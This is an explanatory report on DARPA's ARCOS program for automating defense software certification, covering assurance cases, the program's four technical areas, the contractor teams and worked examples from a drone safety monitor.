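# DARPA's ARCOS Program: Origins, Motivation and Technical Areas

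## Defense software certification before 2019 and DARPA's case for automating it

Automated Rapid Certification Of Software (ARCOS) is a research program on how the US military approves software. Before new software goes into an aircraft, a weapon or a network, officials must decide whether its risk is acceptable, largely by reading test reports, analyses, design documents and quality records. The aim of ARCOS was to have tools evaluate that material so that officials could decide faster.

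The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the arm of the Department of Defense that funds high-risk research by companies and universities, announced ARCOS in May 2019. The program is part of DARPA's Information Innovation Office. In *Supply Chain Dilemmas*, Scherlis (2021), writing as the office's director, listed its four aims as cyber operations, secure and adaptable systems, artificial intelligence and confidence in information.

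### Certification and the assurance case

DARPA's *ARCOS* web page defines certification as the process of determining that a software system's risk is acceptable. Under this definition, the certifier, meaning the official or body that makes the determination, can accept a system with known faults if the remaining risk is acceptable.

Assurance evidence is the material a certifier works from. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for new test and measurement to determine system risk* (2019), the ARCOS solicitation sorted it into four types: tests, simulation and emulation (running the software on an imitation of its hardware), analyses, and records of software quality assurance.

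Evidence settles nothing until someone argues from it. An assurance case is that argument in structured form, with claims about the system at the top and evidence at the bottom. The idea grew out of a series of serious accidents that began with the Windscale nuclear accident of the late 1950s, and European safety engineers have used it for over 40 years, according to *Using Assurance Cases to Guide Verification and Validation of Research Software* (2024). The NASA engineer Holloway, in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, drafted an assurance case for aircraft software whose failure would do little harm. In simplified form it has one claim and two subclaims:

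- The claim is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety.
- The first subclaim is that the software's own requirements satisfy the requirements for the whole system. The evidence is a set of verification results showing that the software requirements comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and trace back to the system requirements.
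- The second subclaim is that the executable code satisfies the software requirements. The evidence comes mainly from tests of the finished program, including tests that it works on the computer it will run on.

The argument also depends on assumptions that none of this evidence supports. Holloway's draft assumes that engineers correctly classified the software as low-risk and that the system requirements are valid and sufficient. If those requirements miss a hazard, the program can pass every test and still be dangerous.

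### What a certifier has to read

Holloway built the example from DO-178C, the civil aviation guidance that lists the objectives airborne software must meet for certification. According to Holloway (2015), in *Explicate '78*, it appeared in December 2011 and regulators recognized it in 2013. The number of objectives rises with the harm a failure could do, from Level D (minor) to Level A (catastrophic); Level E has none. Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *DesCert*, a report by one of the ARCOS research teams, put the total at around 71. Holloway counted the objectives at each level and made a first attempt at sorting them by their role in the argument.

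| Level | Objectives | About the software itself | About confidence in the argument | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 21 | 36 | 14 |
| B | 69 | 20 | 35 | 14 |
| C | 63 | 18 | 31 | 14 |
| D | 26 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

The objectives in the confidence column are the difficult ones for a certifier. One of them is that tests exercise every statement in the program. Holloway points out that software can be correct without such coverage, but a reader then has less reason to believe that it is. About half of the Level A objectives are of this kind, so a certifier has to judge how much they matter as well as check that they are met. DO-178C offers little help with that judgment because it explains almost nothing about how a given objective contributes to safety.

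*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* describes the documents that usually support each objective under a standards-based approach: requirements, specifications, test plans, the reviews, tests and analyses themselves, and further documentation to tie them together. DO-178C is civil guidance, and military programs have their own standards, such as MIL-STD-882E for system safety. The 71 objectives therefore indicate the scale of a certifier's task but are not an exact checklist for a fighter jet.

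Military systems also need an authority to operate, a formal permission based on cybersecurity risk. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 8510.01* (2014) requires every defense information system to have an authorizing official, who permits it to run if the risk is acceptable. A flight-control program could therefore satisfy its safety reviewers and still wait for a security decision. C4ISRNET's *DARPA sees automated tools helping streamline software certification* (2024) reports that a DARPA official at a conference that year called the process "very laborious", but said this was for good reason, since the steps had produced better systems in the past.

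### DARPA's diagnosis

In 2019, DARPA called existing certification practices "antiquated" and unable to keep up with the amount of software the military was deploying. It attributed the problem to two causes.

The first problem was the dependence on human evaluators. DARPA's *Expediting Software Certification for Military Systems, Platforms* (2019), which announced the program, describes them combing through "piles of documentation". The volume can overwhelm even experts, making their evaluations superficial, incomplete or unacceptably long. Evaluators also differ in expertise, experience and bias, and because certification requirements may be vague or badly written, each evaluator has to work out what they were intended to mean. Different evaluators, or the same office at different times, can therefore reach different verdicts on similar evidence.

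The second was the lack of any principled way to build the evaluation of a system out of evaluations of its parts. Evaluators examine a component and its evidence again in every system that contains it. Ray Richards, the ARCOS program manager, noted in the announcement that certification of a subsystem on one platform does not carry over to all the others.

Automation addresses some of these complaints better than others. A tool does not tire, and it applies the same rule every time. But someone still has to interpret a vague requirement before a tool can check it, and if that interpretation is wrong, the tool will repeat the error. Composition is a problem with the evaluation method, so faster reading alone would make the repeated evaluations cheaper without removing the need for them.

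DARPA gave no figures for the delay or expense in its announcement or on its program page. The most concrete estimate comes from a press release by GE (2022), a research contractor in the program, which stated that recertifying modest code changes can take one year and cost $5 million. GE used the same release to advertise its $10.5 million ARCOS project. It named no system and gave no method for the estimate, and "can" leaves open how typical such a case is. Shankar and colleagues, also contractors in the program, stated more broadly that certification is the most expensive part of software development in safety-critical settings, in both time and money, but they gave no figure. Both sources had an interest in presenting the problem as large, but they also had direct experience of it. GE's estimate is therefore reasonable as an order of magnitude for a costly case, but a poor basis for an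 average.

### Evaluating a component once

Written defense policy already favored reuse. The 2014 instruction on authority to operate provided for reciprocal acceptance of authorizations, and an earlier version, as quoted by the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, directed the reuse of authorization documents across the department. But accepting another office's decision about a system is much easier than using an evaluation of one component as evidence about a different system.

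DARPA wanted what the solicitation called compositional certification. Nextgov's *The Pentagon Wants to Automate Software Assurance* (2019) described tools that would establish that individual components are secure and then ensure they remain safe in combination. Results from analyzing a piece of code would carry over to the next system that contains it. The longer-term hope was what Military & Aerospace Electronics called an "app store" for military platforms. Crews would add applications to a baseline platform to suit a mission, and the assurance for the whole system would come from the assurance for its parts.

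Suppose, for illustration, that a component takes 100 days to evaluate and ten systems use it. Evaluating it afresh for each system takes 10 × 100 = 1,000 days. If evaluators instead examine it once and then spend 20 days per system checking that it fits there, the total is 100 + 10 × 20 = 300 days. If each check takes 90 days, the total is 100 + 10 × 90 = 1,000 days, and reusing the evaluation saves no time.

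More generally, let *n* be the number of systems, *E* the days for a full evaluation and *c* the days for each check. Reuse saves time only if *E* + *nc* < *nE*, or *c* < *E*(1 − 1/*n*). If a full evaluation takes 100 days, each check must take less than 90 days with ten systems and less than 50 with two, so a component that few systems share needs a much quicker check for reuse to save time.

Aviation researchers had debated whether certification could be both quick and safe long before ARCOS. *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001), a report that an earlier DARPA program helped to fund, examined the question. Regulators certified an airplane as a whole and had no established basis for certifying components separately. Rushby saw the appeal of separate certification, provided that the argument for integrating a component was cheaper than the traditional argument and no less safe.

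Modular certification is difficult because certification is largely about failure, and failures can cross the boundaries that designers draw between components. Rushby's example is the tires of Concorde. In normal operation they interact with the rest of the aircraft in a few known ways: they carry its weight, grip the runway and give off heat after the wheels retract. Evaluators could list those interactions and test the tires against them. But a disintegrating tire can pierce the fuel tanks in the wings, and no description of the normal interface would include that. The danger might not exist on another aircraft, but evaluators would have to examine the tires on that aircraft to find out, which is the whole-system evaluation that reuse was supposed to avoid. Rushby found this argument compelling and concluded that modular certification in its most general form is infeasible.

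Rushby responded with a narrower proposal that covers only software components sharing computers and communications within a given aircraft, such as an engine controller and thrust reverser software. The proposal has three requirements.

- Partitioning means that the underlying computer architecture stops a failed program from corrupting another program's data or blocking its access to the processor and the network. A failed engine controller can then harm the thrust reverser only by sending bad data or by controlling the engine badly. Concorde had no such barrier between its tires and its tanks.
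- Assume-guarantee reasoning means that evaluators examine the thrust reverser on stated assumptions about the engine controller, and then show that the engine controller meets them. They do the same in the other direction. The reasoning is circular and can go wrong, though Rushby pointed to a version of it with a formally verified proof of soundness.
- The assumptions must cover abnormal behavior as well as normal behavior. The thrust reverser may rely on the engine controller's sensor data, for instance, but it must check that the data are recent and intact, and do something safe if they stop. Evaluators must also show that one component's failure does not set off a worse failure in another, which then rebounds on the first.

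This is a good answer, but Rushby added that the approach is practical only if components do not depend on each other in strong or complex ways. His later slides, *Compositional Assurance*, say that evaluators still have to rule out overlooked interfaces, such as an interaction through the physical equipment that the software controls, and unintended ones, such as those that arise from shared resources or faults. All of this work is part of *c* in the arithmetic above. Something like the 20-day check is plausible where the architecture enforces partitioning, but in an older, tightly coupled system the check could approach the 90 days at which reuse stops saving time. DARPA's case for composition is therefore much stronger for some military systems than for others, and the illustrative 300 days is a best case.

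### Why 2019

DARPA gave two reasons for thinking the time had come to automate the slow certification process. One was the Defense Department's Digital Engineering Strategy, which called on contractors to use design models instead of documents as the authoritative description of a system. Evaluators trained to read documents would then have less to work with, while a tool could analyze the models directly. The strategy was a statement of intent, and DARPA presented it that way; much military software would still arrive with paper documents.

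The other reason was progress in four technologies:

- Model-based design lets engineers analyze a model of a system before they build it, and one technique within it, probabilistic model checking, can calculate how likely the model is to reach a bad state.
- "Big Code" analytics applies data analysis to large collections of software and related documents in order to extract what the code means and does.
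- Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification.
- Assurance case languages express the argument for certification in a form that a machine can read.

DARPA described these fairly cautiously, saying on its program page that model-based techniques "may enable" reasoning that quantifies uncertainty. The assurance case languages turned out to need the most caution, because a machine can read how the claims in an argument are arranged without determining whether the evidence is relevant to them. In 2024, *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, a paper from an ARCOS project, still described judging that relevance as an intellectually demanding manual task for the people who write and evaluate assurance cases.

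### Richards and the earlier programs

Before joining DARPA in January 2016, Richards spent years on the applicant's side of certification, producing mathematical evidence for human evaluators to read. Richards led a research group at the avionics company Rockwell Collins and promoted the industrial use of formal verification to support security accreditations. *Pioneering the Future Advanced Computing Ecosystem* (Richards, 2020) lists Richards's formal analyses for two certifications, one of a microprocessor for the National Security Agency and one of a real-time operating system under the Common Criteria (an international security standard), as well as work on safety-critical software for airliners.

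Richards presented the case for ARCOS at the High Confidence Software and Systems (HCSS) conference in 2019. The abstract, *Automated Rapid Certification of Software* (2019), is available on SoS-VO, a security research site. It lists the same problems as DARPA's program page, in nearly the same words: overwhelmed evaluators, vague requirements, and no means of composition. It also gives the same two reasons for optimism.

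Two DARPA programs were already working on related problems. One, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), which Richards also managed, dealt with resistance to cyberattack. Engineers usually tested for this by attacking a finished system, then redesigned whatever broke. CASE researchers were building tools to derive security requirements before construction, analyze designs against them and adapt existing software to meet them. Both CASE and ARCOS use models and formal analysis during design, when evidence is cheaper to produce.

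Assured Autonomy dealt more directly with assurance cases. It covered autonomous systems with components that learn, such as neural networks for perception, for which existing testing and verification methods were inadequate. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), a March budget document, lists the program's plans for fiscal 2019, including tools to give assurance cases a formal meaning, divide them into modules and generate them automatically from system design descriptions. For fiscal 2020, DARPA planned scalable algorithms to evaluate assurance cases dynamically and requested $25.55 million for the program, compared with $17 million for CASE.

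DARPA's budget document included the automatic generation of assurance cases for learning systems two months before the agency announced ARCOS for military software in general. This shows a shared interest, but it does not establish that ARCOS grew out of the earlier work, and DARPA's announcement did not present ARCOS as the successor to either program. The same budget document contains another possible link to ARCOS. A new program called Accelerating Artificial Intelligence, with a request of $24.1 million for fiscal 2020, was to address defense processes that needed too much human involvement. One of its three application areas was "automated approaches for accreditation of military software systems". However, the document does not name ARCOS, and none of the specific tasks it lists for the new program in fiscal 2020 concerns software accreditation.

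## The May 2019 solicitation, its technical areas and its schedule

DARPA announced ARCOS on May 3, 2019, and released the solicitation, HR001119S0057, on May 10. It was a broad agency announcement (BAA), which is a public call for research proposals. Prospective bidders could attend a proposers day, a briefing on the program, in Arlington, Virginia, on May 14. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported the same day that abstracts were due on May 24 and full proposals on July 9. Teams therefore had 60 days from the release to prepare full proposals for research lasting up to four years.

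### Goals

The immediate goal was to build tools that would evaluate the evidence for a system and use it to generate an assurance case. The certifier would still decide whether to accept the risk. According to Nextgov, the tools would rate each system's security and give a justification that human analysts could review. DARPA expected the users to be military program offices that wanted cheaper and better evaluations, and the contractors who write software for them.

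The longer-term goal was the "app store" of certified applications for a baseline platform. A platform with ten optional applications has 2^10 = 1,024 possible configurations, so certifying each one from scratch would be impractical. This is probably why DARPA considered compositional certification, which reuses evaluations of components, a necessary first step.

The ultimate goal was "continuous certification and mission risk evaluation", but DARPA did not define either term in its announcement. Continuous certification presumably means that tools update the assurance case whenever the software changes, so that approval does not have to wait for a new review. Mission risk evaluation presumably means judging the risk of one configuration on one mission. In the 2021 ARCOS slides, Scherlis used Global Hawk, an unmanned surveillance aircraft that operated under a Certificate of Waiver or Authorization,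 as an example of how an approval can limit what a military system does.

### The four kinds of evidence

DARPA wanted the generated arguments to draw on all four kinds of assurance evidence. To see what each kind contributes, suppose an argument must support the claim that an aircraft's software warns the crew within two seconds of the fuel falling below a reserve level. A module called the fuel monitor receives sensor readings and issues the warning.

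- Test evidence comes from running the module. Engineers send it low-fuel readings and time the warnings. The results hold for the readings they tried, and a different sequence might cause a longer delay.
- Simulation and emulation evidence comes from imitations. Engineers can drain a simulated tank during a simulated flight, or run the software on an emulated flight computer. They can try conditions that would be too dangerous to create in the air, but the results are only as good as the imitation.
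- Analytical evidence comes from reasoning about the code or a model of it. A timing analysis might establish that the monitor never takes longer than 1.4 seconds to respond to a low reading, whatever readings came before. The result covers every input but rests on assumptions, for instance about the speed of the processor.
- Software quality assurance evidence concerns how the developers worked. Records might show that an independent reviewer approved the two-second requirement and that testers used the same version that went into the aircraft. Such records make the other evidence more credible, but they do not establish how long the warning takes.

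Different kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so a combination can be stronger than any one kind. But a combination is harder for a machine to evaluate, because a list of test times, a mathematical bound and a reviewer's signature have no common scale.

### The four technical areas

DARPA divided the work into four parallel strands, which it called technical areas (TAs).

| Technical area | Input | Output | Planned awards |
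|---|---|---|---|
| TA1, evidence generation | New and legacy software | Assurance evidence | Several |
| TA2, evidence curation | Evidence of every kind | The same evidence in one common representation, with its provenance | One |
| TA3, assurance generation | Curated evidence and certification criteria | Assurance cases, checks of their logic and assessments of confidence | Several |
| TA4, quantitative assessment | Tools from the other areas | Progressively harder test software and measurements of progress | One |

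### TA1: generating evidence

TA1 teams were to automate the production of evidence for both new and legacy software. New software is easier because its developers can plan for the evidence while they design the program. Shankar and colleagues took this approach in their ARCOS project. They broke requirements down into properties of the architecture and contracts for individual components, and produced software that tools could analyze by running it and by examining the code. For the fuel monitor, a contract might require a warning within 1.5 seconds of a low reading, which the calculated maximum of 1.4 seconds would satisfy.

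Legacy software often has no such contract. Its requirements may be missing or out of date, so a tool can calculate the 1.4 seconds but cannot determine whether that is fast enough. "Big Code" analytics might recover some of the missing information from the code and related documents. DARPA had already spent several years on this technology in its Mining and Understanding Software Enclaves (MUSE) program, according to FedTech's *DARPA Explores How to Automate Software Assurance Assessments* (2019).

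However, code shows only what a program does, which may differ from what it should do. If a bug makes the fuel monitor take three seconds, a tool that infers the requirement from the code might set the limit at three seconds, and the faulty module would pass.

### TA2: curating evidence

The task in TA2 was to develop one representation for all forms of evidence and to preserve provenance, the record of where each item came from. A common representation reduces the number of converters needed between tools. If five evidence tools supplied three assurance tools directly, engineers might need 5 × 3 = 15 converters. With a shared format, they would need 5 + 3 = 8, plus one more for each additional tool.

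The hard part is designing a format that fits very different kinds of evidence without discarding what makes each meaningful. A format that recorded only "passed" or "failed" would work for both tests and proofs, but a certifier could not tell a handful of tests from a proof about every input. Shankar and colleagues organized their evidence with an ontology, a formal vocabulary for the things in a domain and the relations among them. A tool can use it to record which requirement an analysis concerns and what kind of analysis it was.

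Provenance matters most when software changes. If developers replace version 3.1 of the fuel monitor with version 3.2, the 1.4-second result still applies only to version 3.1. Unless the stored result includes the version number, it will keep supporting a claim about software that nobody has analyzed. GrammaTech (2020), an ARCOS contractor, accordingly described its task as producing evidence that was traceable as well as composable.

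*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) gives a simple example of such links. The title of each table of verification results contains the identifier of a requirement and the name of the tool that checked it. A program identifies the claim that the results support and replaces that claim's existing evidence with the new results. The method assumes that an engineer reviews the updated case before it goes to the certification authority. A representation for ARCOS also had to accommodate evidence that isn't neatly arranged in tables, such as the records of a design review.

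### TA3: building and checking assurance cases

DARPA's goals for TA3 were technology that automatically builds assurance cases for given certification criteria, and trustworthy technology that validates an assurance case and assesses how much confidence it deserves. According to Nextgov, the tools would also determine which security criteria a system has to meet.

For the fuel warning, a TA3 tool might retrieve the timing analysis and generate this argument:

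1. When the fuel falls below the reserve level, a low reading reaches the monitor immediately.
2. The monitor warns the crew within 1.4 seconds of receiving a low reading.
3. Therefore, the software warns the crew within two seconds of the fuel falling below the reserve level.

The timing analysis supports only the statement about the monitor. The conclusion also depends on the statement about the sensor, for which the tool has no evidence yet. An engineer writing the case by hand might notice this and call the sensor's manufacturer. An automatic generator has to detect the gap, search the curated evidence for something to fill it, and report that the claim lacks support if it finds nothing.

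### Why a valid argument can deserve little confidence

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The fuel argument is valid, because 1.4 seconds is less than two. But if the sensor sends a reading only once per second, a low reading can arrive up to a second late, and the warning can take 1 + 1.4 = 2.4 seconds. The argument would still pass an automatic check of its logic, because the mistake is in a premise.

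Small doubts about many premises have a similar effect. If an assurance case relies on ten independent premises, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The software may still be safe, but the argument gives little reason to think so. If the premises are not independent, the chance can be even lower. It is guaranteed only to be at least 1 minus the sum of the individual doubts, which here is zero.

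One way to assess confidence is to search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might not hold. The sensor's one-second interval is a defeater for the fuel argument. *Consistent Logical Automated Reasoning for Integrated System Software Assurance (CLARISSA)*, a set of slides from a TA3 project, proposes that a case is finished when all doubts are resolved and no credible new information would change the judgment. This standard covers far more than logic, and it is difficult to apply because nobody can be sure of having thought of every defeater.

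Automation could make unsound arguments more dangerous, because a tool might produce long, orderly assurance cases much faster than people can examine them, and a reader could easily miss one false premise among hundreds. Military & Aerospace Electronics did not report that DARPA raised this danger directly, but its account of the solicitation includes two relevant requirements. The generated arguments had to be compelling to a knowledgeable human evaluator. DARPA also wanted tools that would assist or automate the assessment of an argument by checking its logic and using the supporting evidence to increase confidence in it.

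Requiring an assurance case to be compelling gives little protection by itself, because experts can find an unsound case compelling. Assessing the evidence protects better because it can expose a false premise. But it fails if the tool that builds the case and the tool that checks it rely on the same mistake, such as a database entry that wrongly describes a sensor as continuous. To catch such errors, DARPA needed someone outside the teams to try the tools on software with known faults.

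### TA4: measuring the tools

The TA4 performer was to provide progressively harder sets of artifacts from software systems and use them to measure the progress of ARCOS technologies. It could, for example, supply the fuel monitor along with a hardware manual that mentions the sensor's one-second interval, and see whether any team's tools connect the two.

Scoring the results is difficult because a useful score has to count both the unsafe software that a tool accepts and the safe software that it rejects. A tool that rejected everything would never approve a dangerous system, but no program office would want it. Speed alone would be a poor measure, since a tool can finish sooner by checking less.

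The assessor also needs correct answers to check the tools against. Scherlis's slide contrasts human with automated evaluation of evidence. Experienced certifiers' verdicts are an obvious benchmark, but DARPA complained that human evaluators are inconsistent, so a tool that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong. Faults that the assessor plants would give a clearer answer, although they may not resemble those that developers introduce by accident.

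### The award rules

DARPA expected to make several awards each for TA1 and TA3, but only one each for TA2 and TA4. A company selected for TA4 could not work in any other technical area. The May 2019 accounts do not include DARPA's reasons for these rules, but the nature of the work suggests some.

It would be natural to hire several teams for TA1, because evidence takes many forms and a team that is good at mathematical proof may have little experience with old, undocumented code. Several TA3 teams would let DARPA compare rival ways of building an argument from the same evidence. In TA2, however, a second common representation would bring back the translation problem the first was meant to remove. A single TA4 performer would give every team the same tests, so their results could be compared.

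The restriction on TA4 seems meant to prevent a conflict of interest. A company that set the tests and also built its own tools could favor problems that suited those tools, even unintentionally.

The arrangement also had risks. Every TA1 and TA3 team would depend on the one TA2 performer, so a late or badly designed representation could delay the whole program. Teams might adapt their tools to the habits of a single assessor. And because the reported restriction applied only to TA4, the same company could apparently generate evidence under TA1 and then build and validate assurance cases under TA3. If it misunderstood a requirement, it could repeat the mistake at every step, and the TA4 performer might be the only outsider able to notice.

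### Phases and the planned progression

DARPA planned ARCOS as a 48-month program with phases of 18, 18 and 12 months. The four technical areas are strands of work that can continue from one phase to the next, so their numbers do not correspond to phases or years.

DARPA planned to evaluate first a single software module, then several interacting modules, and finally a realistic military system. Its announcement did not assign one of these steps to each of the program's three phases, although the matching number suggests that arrangement.

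Each step adds something the previous one leaves out. With the fuel monitor alone, the tools need only establish the 1.4-second response. Once the evaluation includes the sensor's software, the total delay is 2.4 seconds and the claim fails, even though neither module has changed. In a realistic system, the monitor might also share its processor and network with other programs that delay it further. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of modules. Five modules form 10 pairs, while 50 form 1,225.

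If the steps did match the phases, DARPA allowed the least time, twelve months, for the hardest step. That could be enough if the earlier phases' tools already worked well on interacting modules, since the teams would mainly have to apply them on a larger scale. It would be very little time if a realistic system exposed a basic flaw in the common representation or in the method for combining evaluations.

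DARPA gave no budget in its announcement or on the ARCOS program page, and no numerical targets, such as how much faster certification should become or how many wrong verdicts would be acceptable. The clearest standard it offered the public for judging the program is therefore the planned progression, in which the tools should be able to handle a realistic military system by the end of the fourth year.

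## How the program was carried out, from the first contracts to the public tools

In March 2020, eight months after proposals were due, the software analysis company GrammaTech announced an ARCOS contract worth $7.6 million over four years. At least two other projects, DesCert and CLARISSA, have contract numbers from the fiscal year that ended in September 2020.

### The teams

| Technical area | Team | Known funding |
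|---|---|---|
| TA1, evidence generation | GrammaTech | $7.6 million |
| TA1, evidence generation | DesCert: SRI International, Honeywell and the University of Washington | No public figure from the team |
| TA2, evidence curation | GE Research, with GE Aviation Systems, Galois and Guardtime Federal | $10.5 million |
| TA3, assurance generation | CLARISSA: Honeywell, Adelard, SRI International and the University of Texas at Dallas | No public figure from the team |
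| TA4, quantitative assessment | Not named by the other teams | Unknown |

DARPA planned several awards each for TA1 and TA3, so there may have been other teams. The two known sums total $18.1 million, which is a minimum for the whole program. GE Research (2022) announced its project in March 2022, but the DesCert team had already used GE's evidence database in Phase 1, so that work must have started earlier.

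Of the two TA1 teams, DesCert (Design for Certification) worked on new software and GrammaTech worked on old software whose source code may be missing. GrammaTech's *Reverse Architecting Software Binaries* describes recovering a program's design from its executable file, so that engineers can check whether the design matches what the program is supposed to do.

It is unclear who the TA4 performer was. Shankar and colleagues, the DesCert team, mention that TA4 supplied the navigation system of an older Boeing AH-64 Apache attack helicopter, but they do not say who held the contract. Boeing is a natural guess, but another company could have obtained the software.

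Honeywell and SRI worked on both DesCert and CLARISSA. This probably made it easier to connect the tools, but it also meant that the same companies produced evidence and built the arguments that relied on it. DARPA's rule against such overlaps applied only to TA4.

### A low battery, from requirement to test

DesCert's test problem in Phase 1 was a safety monitor for ArduCopter, software that flies drones. The team chose ArduCopter because its navigation functions resemble the Apache helicopter's, its code is open source, and it can run in a simulator. They wrote the monitor, called the Advanced Fail Safe module, themselves and could design it with certification in mind, which made their task easier than that of most certifiers.

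The module runs ten times a second and responds to six problems: flying too high, flying too far, leaving a permitted area, losing GPS, losing contact with the ground, and running low on battery. Under the original plan, the copter was to return to its launch site when the battery fell below one threshold and land immediately when it fell below a lower one.

When the engineers wrote this down precisely, they noticed that the copter needs GPS to return to its launch site, so it could not have followed the plan with a low battery and no GPS. They added a third response, to land immediately if the battery is low and GPS is lost. They found this gap by thinking through the requirements, before any automatic analysis.

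The requirements were written in CLEAR, a restricted form of English that software can interpret. One requirement, paraphrased, is that while GPS is available, the module must switch to returning to the launch point if the battery level is between the two thresholds.

A tool called Text2Test then checked the requirements for general defects, using a solver that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. It found no conflicts but reported that the requirements were incomplete, because they specified no command for a copter with GPS and a 51% charge. This was a false alarm, since the upper threshold was 50% and a separate set of requirements covered normal flight above it. The alarm is relevant to compositional certification because it arose from examining one part of a single module in isolation. The team still had to develop a way of checking the parts both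 separately and together.

Text2Test also generated tests, several of which use values at a threshold or just to either side of it, where a small programming mistake can change the result. In these examples, a copter with GPS should still return to its launch site when its charge is exactly at the lower threshold of 20%. If a programmer wrote "at most 20%" instead of "less than 20%" in the landing rule, the copter would land immediately, and the test at that threshold would reveal the mistake.

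| GPS | Battery level | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 20.01% | Return to launch |
| Available | 20% | Return to launch |
| Available | 19.99% | Land immediately because the battery is critically low |
| Lost | 49.99% | Land immediately because the battery is low and there is no GPS |
| Lost | 50.01% | Continue normal flight |

The last response is correct only for the battery, since other requirements cover the loss of GPS. The tool's status report shows 64.6% coverage for the battery requirements, so about a third of the conditions it was meant to test had no test. Shankar and colleagues show the generated tests in their account of the evidence for this module, but give no results from running them on the module's code.

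### Checking every case in a model

Tests cover only selected values, so the team also used model checking, which examines every state that a model can reach. Text2Test translated the battery requirements into a model. The team then used Sally, SRI's model checker, to verify that the module is not in its normal flight state if the battery falls below a certain threshold.

This result covers every sequence of inputs in the model, but the property is weak. A module that responded to a low battery by hovering until the battery ran out would satisfy it, because hovering is a different state from normal flight. The result also applies only to the requirements, so programmers could still make mistakes when turning correct requirements into code.

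Shankar and colleagues are frank about the limitations of this work:

- They had translated only a few examples into Sally's language, and they had not yet established that the translation preserves the meaning of the requirements.
- Sally could check only that something is always true of the model. It could not check more complex statements about time, such as a statement that the copter eventually lands.
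- They had tried their code analysis tools on isolated examples, but had not systematically produced evidence about the source code.
- Only one of their tools, Honeywell's test generator HiLiTE, had gone through qualification, the process of showing that a tool is reliable enough for certification work.

The lack of qualified tools is probably the most serious limitation for a certifier, because if a tool replaces a human check, someone has to establish that the tool works. The team said rigorous qualification would have been extremely costly and distracted them from research. Qualification costs could cancel much of the saving from automation unless many projects share the same tools.

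### Recording the evidence in RACK

GE and Galois built the Rapid Assurance Curation Kit (RACK), a database that links pieces of evidence to each other. It is based on PROV, a standard for recording provenance that has three basic categories. An entity is a thing, such as a version of a document. An activity produces or uses entities. An agent is the person or tool responsible.

In the low-battery example, the requirements are an entity. Text2Test is the agent in an activity that produces a second entity, the Sally model, and RACK records that the model derives from the requirements. The model-checking run is another activity, which uses the model and the property to produce a result. A certifier can follow these links from the result back to the requirements. If an engineer changes the battery requirements, the same links should show which results are out of date.

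RACK's basic vocabulary had no specific categories for some of the things the DesCert team needed to record, including some uses of tools, so the team added its own. This was reasonable, but it weakens the benefit of a common format, because another team's software would have to understand the additions to make full use of the evidence.

### How CLARISSA questions an argument

CLARISSA's tools examine the assurance case itself. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* explains the method with an assurance case for ArduCopter.

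An engineer first labels each claim with an object, a property and an environment. For the claim that the ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment, the object is the software and the property is being fit for purpose. A program then translates the whole case into logic:

- Evidence becomes a fact.
- An argument becomes a rule, under which a claim holds if the claims below it hold.
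- A defeater, or reason for doubt, becomes a condition that counts against a claim.
- The top-level claim becomes a query, which asks whether the claim follows from the facts and rules.

Suppose the rule is that software is fit for purpose if it meets its intent, is correct and is innocuous, which means that any functions beyond the intent do not make the system unsafe. In symbols:

fit ← intent ∧ correct ∧ innocuous

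If the case supports only *intent* and *correct*, the query fails. The solver, s(CASP), can then run the opposite query to find out why the software is not fit, and return an explanation that identifies the missing property. The solver treats any claim it cannot derive as false, so missing evidence counts against the system, which is a sensible default for safety.

To find contradictions, engineers list combinations of properties that cannot occur together. A case might claim in one place that a program has no vulnerabilities and in another that it has residual security risks. The solver searches the case for any object with both properties. Engineers can also require all objects of a certain type to share a property. In the ArduCopter example, one rule required every assessment to be complete, and the solver found that the security assessment was not.

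The published examples do not show CLARISSA processing the low-battery requirement, but they do show how much the method depends on people. The solver can detect a conflict between two properties only if someone has written a rule about them, and it cannot check whether a label accurately describes the evidence.

Adding the labels by hand is tedious, so the team tried using language models. *Assuring Transformative Technologies* (Bloomfield, 2024) puts their accuracy at about 96% on a collection of anonymized claims. If errors are independent, the chance of translating 100 claims without a mistake is 0.96^100, or about 2%. A person would still have to check the labels in a case of realistic size.

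### Measuring confidence

A valid argument can rest on weak evidence, so CLARISSA also includes ways to measure confidence. In October 2023, Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *CLARISSA*, recommended asking how well evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. For evidence *E* and claim *C*, one of their measures is:

log [P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)]

Suppose a correct battery monitor always passes a set of tests. If a faulty monitor would pass 90% of the time, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and its base-10 logarithm is about 0.05, so passing is very weak evidence that the monitor is correct. If a faulty monitor would pass only 1% of the time, the ratio is 100 and the logarithm is 2, so passing is much stronger evidence.

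The team favored combining confidence across an argument by adding up the doubts. If three subclaims have doubts of 1%, 2% and 2%, the doubt about the claim they support is 5%. This is cautious because it does not assume that the subclaims are independent. But 100 subclaims with a doubt of 1% each would give a total of 100%, so the method is informative for a large case only if the evidence for each part is very strong.

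### The schedule and DARPA's account in 2024

By May 2022, DARPA had changed the program's leadership. A Defense Department web page dated May 9 lists DARPA as the sponsor and William Martin, not Richards, as project lead.

The early work matched DARPA's plan to begin with a single module. In Phase 1, DesCert produced evidence only for the function that decides how to respond to an emergency, leaving out a second module that passes messages to the flight software. The team planned to move on to systems with several components, and to security and fault tolerance.

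By May 2024, the teams had connected their tools. *Property-Driven Continuous Assurance of Software Designs* (Varadarajan, 2024) presented a demonstration workflow for the copter, which now covered security properties as well as safety properties. DesCert's tools generate evidence and load it into RACK. The workflow then identifies what has changed and updates the assurance case. If the new evidence shows that the software violates a property, the workflow adds a defeater to the case. This is the closest the teams' publications come to the continuous certification that DARPA wanted, although the paper did not report how well the workflow worked on a military system.

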